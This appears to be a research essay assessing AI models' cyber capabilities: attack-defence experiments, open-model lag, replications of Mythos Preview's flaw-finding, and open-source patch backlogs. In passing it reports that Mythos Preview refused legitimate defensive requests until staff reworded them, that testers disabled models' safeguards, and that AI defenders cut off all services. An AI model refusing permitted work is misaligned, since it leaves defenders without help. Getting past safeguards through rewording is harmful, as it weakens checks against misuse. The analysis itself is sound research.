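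Balassone and colleagues present this as evidence against the view that AI favours attackers. The evidence is weak, because failing to find a difference in 46 attempts does not show that the sides are equal. Under the strictest definition, the results are compatible with anything from a 4-point lead for defenders to a 30-point lead for attackers.

Another reasonable definition of success would count every machine that no intruder entered. By that definition, defenders succeeded 33 times out of 46 (72%), although attackers often failed for lack of time or skill. The defenders also had their machines' passwords, while the attackers had only an address. Nobody can repeat the matches with a newer model on the same platform, because the platform's owner has closed it.

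In April 2026 Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested Opus 4.6 as an attacker on larger networks. On a network of six machines with no defender, the attacker captured all six flags in under half an hour. When an AI defender protected one of the two web servers, the attacker went in through the other and captured four flags. When a single defender controlled all six machines, the attacker captured none in an hour, and running the defender cost $2.81.

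On a network of 30 machines, defenders with full coverage cut the number of flags the attacker captured from 20 to zero, but they did it by blocking so much traffic that every server became unreachable. This defence would have counted as a failure in the earlier study, which required defenders to keep services running.

Results on two professional training ranges were mixed. In a military scenario, the attacker captured all 16 machines when there was no defender, but none when a defender was present. In a company scenario, the defender slowed the attack by a factor of three and cut the number of captured machines by 45%. A smaller model defending the same company network locked itself out and lost 11 of 13 machines, as many as were lost with no defender.

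The defenders on these two ranges also had network maps, administrator passwords and 30 minutes to prepare. The researchers reasonably argue that real defenders know their own networks. But real defenders seldom know that an attack will start in half an hour, and they cannot ignore the people working on the network.

### How soon open models catch up

Defenders' head start can last only as long as open-weight models lag behind closed ones. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on its own servers and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the model on 23 July.

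On *ExploitBench*, Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open model in June. Kimi K3 produced no full exploits for the 41 flaws, while the strongest closed models produced 20 on average. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the range once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times.

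AISI and CAISI called these results preliminary. Kimi K3's overall rating is based on *ExploitBench* alone, so it is less certain than the other models' ratings. The testers also switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For a criminal with an ordinary account, the practical gap between Kimi K3 and the closed models may therefore be smaller than the gap in their scores. Moonshot later published Kimi K3's weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

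Estimates of the lag vary with the skill tested. AISI found in July that GLM-5.2 matched closed models from 4 months earlier on short tasks but from almost 7 months earlier on The Last Ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also puts the model level with Opus 4.6, which came out 4 months before it. In October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, was 6 to 7 months behind on the cyber index. In May, Epoch AI had put the lag for AI in general at 4 months.

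Open models can also be much cheaper to run. AISI estimates that a full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6. Extra attempts help if the model sometimes succeeds, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

These measurements suggest how long the head start that began in April 2026 might last against attackers who wait for a model they can download for free. If open models reach Mythos Preview's level after the usual 6 to 7 months, the head start ends in October or November 2026. But AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will reproduce the sudden jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If open models instead follow the older trend with the same delay, they would take another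 7 months, because Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of that trend, and the head start would last until May or June 2027.

Attackers who can steal a model or use one from a rival company may not have to wait that long. The publicly available GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones less than a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, although it was far behind that model at exploiting browser flaws. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks such abilities are increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, any developer that improves its coding model may unintentionally shorten the head start.

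Developers of open models can lengthen the head start a little. In August, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model could find and exploit flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is about a third of the median patching time in Verizon's study.

### People with and without AI

A model's score when it works alone does not show how much it helps a person. AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to measure this help in a randomised trial, published in May 2026 as *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three chains of hacking challenges, and half of them could use chatbots such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

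Almost nobody completed the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical experience. Most of the trial's estimates were too uncertain to rule out chance, and splitting a trial of this size by skill level made it easy to miss a moderate benefit. The models' safeguards also limited how much they helped people, since half of those with AI received at least one refusal.

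Within a month, these results no longer reflected what novices could do. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands itself, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only when a process froze.

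Aguirre and colleagues had tested people who asked a chatbot for advice and then had to carry out the attack themselves. An agent carries out the attack for the user, so a novice's lack of skill matters much less. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. That is plausible, but they did not run a new trial with novices. The practice systems also had no active defenders, so the result does not show that a novice could break into a well-run company.

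Another controlled experiment tested the use of AI in reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Attackers use it to find flaws, and defenders use it to study malicious software. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, 2026) reports that AI doubled the rate at which 24 novices came to understand programs, bringing them up to the level of experts, but the 24 experts gained almost nothing. An earlier account of the study, also titled *Decompiling the Synergy* (EURECOM, 2025), explains that experts often followed the AI's confidently worded reports of nonexistent flaws, and the time they lost outweighed the occasional gains.

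Both studies suggest that AI models from 2025 helped novices more than experts. Mythos Preview reports fewer flaws that don't exist than earlier models did, so experts might gain more from it, but neither study tested a model that strong.

### Few tests measure defence

Only one benchmark in Epoch AI's index, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, is explicitly about defence. It gives a model reports about attackers' methods and asks it to write rules that would detect those methods in a company's records. Epoch AI's CTI-REALM score for Mythos Preview comes from the weaker early checkpoint. The index can therefore show that the model was months ahead of the trend at attacking, but it provides very little evidence about whether the model was also ahead at defending.

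Offensive tests are somewhat relevant to defence, since defenders also need to find flaws. But a high score for exploiting browser flaws is little evidence that a model can write reliable patches, notice an intruder or install updates without interrupting people's work.

In July 2026, AISI described a two-week defensive exercise in which its staff used several advanced models to look for mistakes in the settings of a test copy of its research platform. They found and fixed several mistakes, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Fixing these was a real benefit, but no second team searched without AI, so the exercise cannot show how much the models added.

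Defensive tests are harder to build. In June 2026, Prinos and Brush presented what they call the first framework for testing AI agents that configure commercial security software, in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*. They ran an automated attacker against a laboratory network protected by a Microsoft product. Such products now contain AI that makes its own decisions, so when an attack fails, it can be hard to tell whether the agent's settings stopped it or the product would have stopped it anyway. Sperisen and colleagues add that tests with active defenders cost much more and that the results depend on the defenders' skill.

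AISI said in April and again in May that it planned to add active defences to its ranges. To measure how much a model helps defenders, it would need to run the same attack against defenders with and without the model and count the machines lost and services interrupted each time.

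## Whether cheaper models and older tools find the same flaws

The effect of releasing a model depends on what it adds to the tools people already have. In the worked example, the value of −40 for arming attackers was based on the assumption that attackers had nothing as good. When rival models reduced that value to −10, the threshold for general release rose from 10% to 21%. But defenders can use those rival models too. If their gain from restricted release also falls, from +12 to the +4 they would get from an ordinary tool, the threshold rises to 30%.

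If equally good tools already exist, releasing the new model to everyone does less harm and restricting it protects less, but the model is also less useful to defenders. Anyone who argues that cheap models already do what Mythos Preview does is therefore disputing both Anthropic's warning about the model and the benefits it promises defenders.

### What AISLE showed the models

The best-known evidence for that argument is *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, which appeared within two days of Anthropic's April announcement. Stanislav Fort, who wrote it, is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and repairing flaws. He gave eight models only the function that contained the FreeBSD flaw. He told them that the function handled login data from the network and that the incoming message set the data's length, then asked them to look for security problems. Each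 model answered once, without tools. All eight found the flaw, including a small open model that cost $0.11 per million tokens.

The OpenBSD flaw was harder to identify. It depends on how the system compares packet numbers that return to zero after reaching a maximum. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester, points out that Fort's prompt included an instruction to consider this wraparound. Even so, only GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, explained the whole flaw. Another model, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly, rated the OpenBSD code as robust.

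A reader then noticed that one of the small models also reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort tested this by running several models three times on each version. Every model found the flaw in the old code every time, but only GPT-OSS-120b correctly reported no flaw in the repaired code every time, and three models raised a false alarm in all three runs on it. The original test could not reveal these false alarms, and a model that calls all code vulnerable will never miss a flaw. Most of these models did more than that, because they also worked out how much memory the faulty code had left.

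Fort stated that his results were an upper bound on what the models would achieve if they searched without help. Others repeated the results without this qualification. For example, Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* says that AISLE "was able to replicate many of Anthropic's published anecdotes", but doesn't mention who had selected the code. According to the penetration tester's essay, Schneier apparently advises AISLE.

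### From one function to a whole program

The faulty FreeBSD function is about 60 lines long, in a file of 1,653 lines, inside a kernel (the core of the operating system) of roughly 7.5 million lines. By selecting the function, Fort had removed more than 99.99% of the code that an unaided search would have to cover.

Two other companies gave models the whole file. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) asked each model eight times, in a simple prompt, to find the vulnerability. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* had the model divide the file into chunks, then had a separate copy of the model examine each chunk. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded. A Semgrep run counts as a success if its main finding identified the right function and at least part of the cause, and a Vidoc Security run counts if it reached the same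 underlying flaw.

| What the model received | FreeBSD, Opus 4.6 | FreeBSD, GPT-5.4 | OpenBSD, Opus 4.6 | OpenBSD, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file (Semgrep) | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Whole file, in chunks (Vidoc Security) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Faulty function only (Semgrep) | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Opus 4.6 never found the OpenBSD flaw when it read the file whole, but found it every time when separate copies read the file in chunks. The samples are small and the companies scored their results differently, but the working method seems to matter about as much as the choice of model. Both companies told the models which file to search, and Vidoc Security does not report how many false alarms came from the other 41 chunks of the FreeBSD file. On two other flaws Anthropic had publicised, in FFmpeg and wolfSSL, the models Vidoc Security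 tested produced useful leads but never identified the flaw.

All three companies have a commercial interest in the answer. AISLE and Vidoc Security sell the systems that surround a model, and both concluded that the system matters more than the model. Semgrep sells code-scanning software and concluded, among other things, that conventional filtering before the AI analyzes the code improves the results.

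In *System Over Model*, published about a week after his first post, Fort answered the objection about selected code. He wrote a simple scanner that gives a cheap model every file in a project. The model describes the file, lists possible flaws and then reviews its own list several times. OpenAI's small GPT-5.4-nano found the famous flaw in two of three runs when given the whole FreeBSD file, and GPT-OSS-120b found it in all three. Both models cleared the repaired file every time.

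Fort then ran the scanner on the entire FreeBSD kernel for ten hours. Hundreds of suspected flaws passed the model's own review, and he examined the 30 to 40 that the model was most confident about. Several were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one bug, and the project's security team began investigating another that was about 26 years old. The model fees for all of this, including a scan of OpenBSD, totaled less than $100.

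This is good evidence that cheap models can find new bugs in a large, well-maintained program, but weaker evidence that they would have found the same flaws as Mythos Preview. Fort does not report where the famous flaw would have ranked among the hundreds, and a reviewer who stops after 40 might never reach it. He also doesn't claim to have rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw. The simple scanner reliably detected only a handful of 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE's commercial system had found earlier.

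In *System Over Model, Tested*, the security blogger clearbluejar independently tested the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files, using two open models. Both models missed the famous flaw at first. One, Google's Gemma 4 31B, reported 30 other flaws, only one of which was real. But Gemma found the famous flaw in all 17 further runs on the faulty file, so anyone who judged the model by its first run would have been wrong.

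The false alarms were a more lasting problem. An extra step that checked whether an attacker could reach each suspected flaw cut the 30 reports to 5. It also kept the famous flaw when clearbluejar added it to the list. Since the blogger designed this step after seeing the false alarms, it still needs a test on different code.

### The curl case

Curl is a program for transferring data, with more than twenty billion installations. Before anyone ran Mythos Preview on it, AI tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in less than a year, including fixes for about a dozen confirmed vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), on his site daniel.haxx.se, that he accepted an offer of access to the model but never received it. Someone else eventually scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code for him,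 and he received the report on 6 May.

The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team spent several hours on them and accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three others described behaviour that curl's documentation already mentioned, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with very few false alarms.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview was "primarily marketing", because he saw no sign that it found more problems or more advanced ones than the earlier tools had. He added that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find, and that the model might do better on other projects. He still considers AI in general far better at finding flaws than traditional code analysers.

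In early June, Epoch AI favoured the explanation that earlier tools had left almost nothing to find, so even a perfect model would have produced a short list. But *Release presentation*, also on Stenberg's site, listed 18 vulnerabilities for curl's next release later that month, a record for the project. Four were of medium severity. Only one of the 18 came from the Mythos Preview report, while AISLE had found six, according to Paganini (2026) in *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*. Many of the vulnerabilities the scan missed were probably already in the code on 6 May.

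The missed flaws do not show that Mythos Preview was worse than the other tools, because they compare a single scan with the work of many people. Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* says that by late May the project was receiving more than one security report a day, many from people using AI. A closer comparison is the week that an engineer from Trail of Bits spent on curl in cooperation with OpenAI. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 12 June 2026 reports that this produced 22 issues, one of which the team was treating as a confirmed vulnerability. The Mythos Preview scan had done about as well.

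On 24 August Stenberg wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security could find nothing more in curl. AISLE then submitted 29 reports, and within days the maintainers accepted six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, presents this as a six-to-zero victory. In his *Daniel's week* email of 5 September 2026, Stenberg wrote that AISLE had submitted most of the reports still awaiting review, and that some of the waiting reports described real vulnerabilities.

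This comparison is stronger than AISLE's first one because the maintainers judged the findings and nobody knew the answers beforehand. But Fort does not say how much AISLE spent or which models it used, and AISLE has used Anthropic's models before. The comparison is good evidence for AISLE's system, but it does not show that a cheap model can replace Mythos.

New flaws were still being found in curl in November, when Anthropic's free scanning service reported 45 more vulnerabilities. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reports that the team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. By then the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026.

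The earlier tools had therefore removed many of the easy flaws, while one scan by Mythos Preview was far from exhaustive. Curl is also an unusual test. Firefox is larger and more complicated. Opus 4.6 had already searched parts of it, yet according to the penetration tester's essay, Mythos Preview found 271 of the 423 security bugs that Mozilla fixed in April. Those figures do not show how many Opus 4.6 would have found with the same effort.

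### What the replications leave out

None of these replications tested whether an older model could build a working exploit. Vidoc Security's *Why Mythos Doesn't Change Much* treats finding a bug and building an exploit as separate capabilities. Fort told his models which protections FreeBSD lacked and asked how an attacker might use the flaw. Their plans looked plausible, but he did not run any. He accepts that exploitation may depend more on the most advanced models but argues that defenders seldom need to build exploits.

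Other models were far worse than Mythos Preview at writing exploits, both in Anthropic's tests and on *ExploitBench*. This matters for deciding whether to release the model, because attackers need an exploit to use a flaw, while defenders can repair it without one. If older models find flaws about as well as Mythos Preview but rarely exploit them, the newer model helps attackers more than the replications suggest. AISLE's test is therefore a poor argument against restricting it.

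Defenders gain something from a model that can write exploits, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. Suppose a maintainer needs two hours to check each report. If one report in 30 is real, as in clearbluejar's first run with Gemma, each real defect takes 60 hours of checking. If 91% are real, the rate Anthropic was claiming in September, each takes about 2.2 hours. A cheap search can therefore still be expensive once somebody pays for the checking. The actual difference in checking time is probably smaller, because Anthropic uses a broad definition of "real" and curl's maintainers accepted only one vulnerability in five.

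### A fair comparison

The largest comparison so far, Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (August 2026), is still limited in scope. It covered four programs and one type of flaw, in which changing an identifier lets a user reach someone else's data. Human reviewers had confirmed 144 examples. Of the flaws Mythos reported, 80% were real, but it found only 20 of the 144 (13.9%), which placed it 15th of 17 configurations. The open model GLM 5.2 found 16.0%, and Claude Opus 5 found 38.2%.

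Mythos was available only inside an Anthropic product that searches for many types of flaw, while the other models ran with Semgrep's standard prompt. An AI judge scored Mythos, and fixed matching rules scored the others. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 6.5 times the share of flaws in one setup as in another when only the surrounding software changed. Semgrep discloses all of this, but these differences make the ranking a poor guide to the models' own ability to find flaws.

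A fair test would give every model the same version of the same programs. Some programs should have been searched for flaws as heavily as curl and others barely searched, because a model may find little that is new in the first kind and a great deal in the second. The flaws should be unknown when the test begins, so that no model can repeat a published answer. Each model would start with the whole program and a general instruction written by someone who does not know where any flaws are.

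The budget should be set in money, since a cheap model may do well by making many attempts. It should cover the reviewers' time, or a model could win by submitting thousands of guesses. Each model could submit a ranked list, and reviewers would read only as many reports as the budget allowed. The first round could run every model in the same software to compare the models themselves, and a second could use each developer's preferred software to compare the products people can buy.

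People who know the code should judge the reports without knowing which model wrote them. An editor would first have to rewrite the reports in one short format, because models have recognisable styles. The judges should also agree in advance on what counts as a vulnerability. Curl raised its standard for low-severity flaws during 2026, so its acceptance rates for May and November are not directly comparable.

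The most important score for a release decision is the number of real flaws that only the new model finds. If older models find 40 flaws and the new one finds 50, with 30 found by both, the new model has added 20 even though the totals differ by only 10. It has also missed 10 that the older models found. Running the older models again would show how many of those 20 they would find on a second attempt. The test would also need a few hundred flaws to distinguish a model that finds 60% of them from one that finds 50%, far more than the two at the centre of the argument in April.

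Exploitation needs a separate score, with every model starting from the same confirmed flaws and facing the protections real users have switched on. Otherwise, a model that finds few new flaws but can exploit most known ones would look harmless.

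## Records of flaws found and repaired

Finding a flaw protects people only after the repair reaches the computers they use. A model's defensive benefit is the attacks and damage that these repairs prevent. Nobody can observe attacks that did not happen, so companies report what they can count, which is mostly flaws.

The security company SRLabs (2026) lists four steps between finding a flaw in open-source software and reducing any risk: the maintainers accept the report, merge a fix and release it, and then everyone who builds on the software adopts that release. Flaws also differ greatly in danger, so repairing one that criminals were about to use on a million machines reduces risk more than repairing a thousand in code that hardly anyone runs.

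### From 23,019 candidates to 75 patches

Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview and published the results in *Project Glasswing* (22 May 2026). Each row in this table is a subset of the row above it.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| All candidates | 23,019 |
| Mythos Preview rated them high or critical | 6,202 |
| A reviewer checked them | 1,752 |
| The reviewer found a real flaw | 1,587 |
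| The reviewer agreed it was high or critical | 1,094 |

About nine in ten of the reviewed findings were real, and about six in ten were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic applied the six-in-ten rate to all 6,202 findings and predicted nearly 3,900 serious flaws. That assumes the 4,450 unreviewed findings were as likely to be serious as the reviewed ones.

Anthropic also reported that it had disclosed 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. These figures should not be added as two more rows, because Anthropic counted them on a different basis. Some maintainers ask for everything the model finds, and Anthropic had sent them 1,129 reports without reviewing them first. For these it used the model's own ratings, which classed 175 as high or critical. For the rest it used the rating of a maintainer or an outside firm where one existed.

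The numbers also don't form a single series. Another 827 confirmed serious flaws were waiting for disclosure. Even without the 175, the disclosed and waiting flaws total 1,182, more than the 1,094 in the last row. This may be because reviewers raised the severity of some flaws that the model had rated lower.

The 75 patches cover 14% of the 530 flaws. Anthropic says the figure is low because most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people who do this work were already overloaded. It adds that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. That average probably reflects the quick repairs, since most of the flaws are still unpatched.

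Other accounts from the same week report 97 patches because they include flaws of every severity. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) uses this wider count, which can be compared with Anthropic's latest figures. The November column also includes findings by other Claude models.

| All severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
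| Outside firms reviewed | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Firms judged real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Maintainers patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Maintainers released roughly 23 of these patches a week between the two dates, and at that pace they would need almost four years to patch the rest. The true backlog is smaller, since some reports are false alarms and Anthropic misses some unannounced fixes.

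It is fairer to follow the same flaws over time, because a flaw reported in October has had little time to be patched by 2 November. The 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May had all had at least 90 days to be patched by 20 August. Around the end of August, Anthropic counted 421 patches. Even if all of them fixed flaws from that early group, only 26% of the group would have been repaired.

Maintainers are one bottleneck, and reporting is another. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports came through them. Some of the difference is duplicates, but Anthropic acknowledges that it also holds many confirmed flaws it has not had the capacity to report.

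### Why other counts are lower

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 217 fixes, with only 15 added since September. These figures come from Anthropic's public ledger, which lags behind its summary, where the count rose by 208 over the same period.

VulnCheck makes the record look worse than it is by comparing the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates, including flaws that maintainers could not patch because nobody had told them about them. In the ledger's glossary, Anthropic uses "duplicate" for a repeat of one of its own findings, but VulnCheck treats the rise in duplicates, from 2 to 1,670, as a sign that other people found the flaws first. The criticism that repairs are slow is still correct whichever count one uses.

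VulnCheck has traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the 93,450 published in 2026 by early November. But CVE counts are a poor measure of repairs, because some maintainers fix flaws without requesting a CVE, and a single CVE for Firefox covers 154 bugs.

### Companies that repair their own code

The clearest record of repairs comes from Mozilla, which makes Firefox. In 2025 it fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, that rose to 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026 and to 423 in April. Of the April total, Mythos Preview found 271, which were fixed in Firefox 150, and outsiders reported 41. Mozilla found the other 111 itself, about a third with Mythos Preview, a third with other models and a third with methods such as fuzzing.

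Anthropic points out that the 271 bugs are more than ten times what Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla partly credits its own software, which it improved over the same months. The software makes a model write and run a test for each suspected bug, and discards any it cannot reproduce. The tenfold rise therefore doesn't measure the difference between the models.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high, 80 moderate and 11 low. It rates a bug high based on the kind of crash it causes, without trying to write an exploit, and an attacker would usually need to combine several such bugs to take over a computer. Some of the 180, including escapes from the sandbox that isolates web pages from the rest of the machine, would still have removed obstacles for an attacker.

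Mozilla's logs also contain evidence of a benefit that counts of flaws don't include. The models repeatedly tried to escape the sandbox by tampering with certain shared objects in the browser's privileged code. These attempts failed because Mozilla had earlier locked those objects by default, a single design change that blocked a whole family of attacks.

More than 100 people contributed code to the repairs, which reach most users through automatic updates. Few organisations can match either of these.

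Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. The company found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and its staff considered the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Anthropic's update does not give the number of bugs Cloudflare repaired, or the number of repairs for the more than 10,000 serious flaws that Anthropic's roughly 50 partners had found by then.

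Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that other leading models found a fair number of the same bugs as Mythos Preview when they ran in the same software. The other models tended to stop after describing a bug, while Mythos Preview could combine several minor ones into a working attack. That ability helps a defender decide which minor bugs to repair first. Mythos Preview also sometimes refused legitimate requests until Cloudflare's staff reworded them, which is a problem for a defender with a deadline.

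Businesses can repair their own code quickly even with weaker models. In three weeks, customers of a new Anthropic product used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, over twenty times the number of open-source patches in the May count. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to ownership, since a company can fix a flaw in its own program without persuading a volunteer to do it. Anthropic does not break the 2,100 down by severity. Opus 4.7 was generally available, so these repairs show a benefit from AI but not from giving defenders restricted access to Mythos Preview.

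### Volunteer maintainers

Many important open-source projects have a few unpaid maintainers, and some have none. "There's no one you can call," a Red Hat executive says in TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026).

Each report takes hours or days to evaluate, according to CNCF's *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026). The encryption project OpenSSL used to receive about nine reports a month and now receives about 70, as Poireault (2026) writes in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. If each took a hypothetical four hours, which is a modest assumption, the monthly work would rise from 36 hours, about a week of one person's time, to 280 hours, nearly two full-time jobs. Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of Linux, has called its security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable". Many reports are duplicates,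 because people who run similar tools on the same code find the same flaws.

Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. Slower reporting leaves known flaws in place for longer, but faster reporting would not help a project that is already at its limit. A project that can patch five flaws a month will patch no more than five whether it receives ten reports or fifty, and it could patch fewer if handling fifty reports takes up the time needed to write patches. It matters more that the project patches the five most dangerous flaws first.

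Paying outsiders to report flaws makes the backlog worse when nobody pays for repairs. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* attributes the closure of reward programmes, including curl's, to this backlog.

In October 2026 Anthropic moved some of the checking to maintainers with its free OSS Scanner, which sends reports that no human has reviewed to projects that sign up. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) describes a trial in which professional testers examined 97 of an early version's high and critical findings, accepted 85, marked 11 as duplicates and rejected one. By 9 November, according to VulnCheck, curl's maintainers had confirmed six of 34 published reports as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and rejected 19. They had not yet assessed the other nine. The two results are not directly comparable, since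 the testers saw only serious findings from 48 projects and curl's team applied its own rules to a program that others had already searched heavily.

The scanner can still save time for projects that have staff. An OpenSSL employee said that Anthropic's raw reports were as good as people's and sometimes better, and that an attached exploit lets an engineer verify the flaw immediately. Anthropic recommends the service only to teams that already keep up with their serious reports, so it does little for the projects in the most trouble. Those projects may benefit more from the engineers that companies have promised. In May, IBM and Red Hat announced a $5 billion effort with 20,000 engineers to find flaws and supply tested patches, and the security company Chainguard committed $50 million and 100 engineers. The number of patches these programmes produce will be a better measure of their success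 than the size of their budgets.

### The rise in serious CVEs

Epoch AI counted high- and critical-severity CVEs at 21 organisations to see whether Mythos Preview had changed how many flaws defenders find. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Most of the flaws were already in the software, so the rise does not mean that programs became worse.

Increased spending alone could have produced the same rise, although the timing suggests that Mythos Preview was responsible. If an older model finds one serious flaw for every $10,000 spent, a company spending $100,000 a month would find ten flaws a month. With a monthly budget of $362,000, it would find about 36 using the same model. In practice, later flaws would probably cost more to find, so the budget would have to rise further. Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos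 Preview, and OpenAI's Daybreak programme added to the total.

Mozilla's monthly fixes had already more than doubled before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, then rose about sixfold in April. Mozilla had both a new model and better software around it that month, so either or both could explain the rise.

The cause matters for a release decision. If spending caused most of the rise, defenders could get much of the benefit by spending more on models already on sale, and restricted access to a stronger model would deserve less credit for the rise. The repairs still protect users, whichever model found the flaws.

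### How a patch can increase risk

Attackers can learn about a flaw from the published patch that repairs it. A one-line fix to the calendar library would reveal which function is faulty and how long a title must be to trigger the flaw, so attackers would only have to write the exploit.

AI has made that last step cheap. Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, at about $2,000 each, according to Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*. Open-source projects face an extra difficulty because they often work in public. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can build exploits from public clues, which makes keeping a flaw secret until an agreed date less effective. Mozilla restricts access to its reports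 on fixed bugs until most users have updated, according to its *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026). But the changed code can reveal the flaw even when the report is hidden, as Epoch AI's October experiment with Firefox fixes showed.

Organisations are taking longer to install patches. In Verizon's 2026 study, the median time rose to 43 days from 32 a year earlier, and the share of known exploited flaws that organisations had fully patched fell from 38% to 26% (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026). The security company Qualys supplied more than a billion repair records for the study (Abbasi, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, 2026). Because only 26% of these flaws were fully patched, the median probably leaves out many that organisations never finished repairing, so the typical wait may be longer.

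In IT Brew's *By the numbers*, Verizon's lead author calls faster patching "impossible" at current volumes and recommends defences that limit what an intruder can reach. The typical organisation had 16 known exploited flaws to patch in 2025, up from 11. Even the best organisations fix only 30% to 40% of cases in the first week. By comparison, Pogorelec (2026) reports in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* that 71% of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 began within a week of disclosure.

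The rating agency Moody's more recently found that known exploited flaws took a median of 87 days to patch, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*. That is longer than Verizon's figure of 43 days, but the two companies may have studied different kinds of organisation, so the gap does not prove that patching slowed during 2026.

Releasing a patch can increase exposure if organisations install it slowly, and a calculation shows when this happens. Suppose attackers have an exploit three days after a patch appears, which is Rapid7's average for high-severity flaws, and organisations install the patch at a steady rate. Without a patch, attackers might find the flaw at a random point in the year and then use it until the year ends. The patch reduces exposure within the first year if the chance of such a discovery is above the figure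 in the last column.

| Median time to install | Average days exposed after the patch | Patch helps in year one if the chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 8 | 4% |
| 43 days | 59 | 32% |
| 87 days | 116 | 63% |

Repairing almost any flaw is worthwhile if the median time is a week, but if it is 87 days, repairing an obscure flaw that attackers had little chance of finding increases exposure during the first year.

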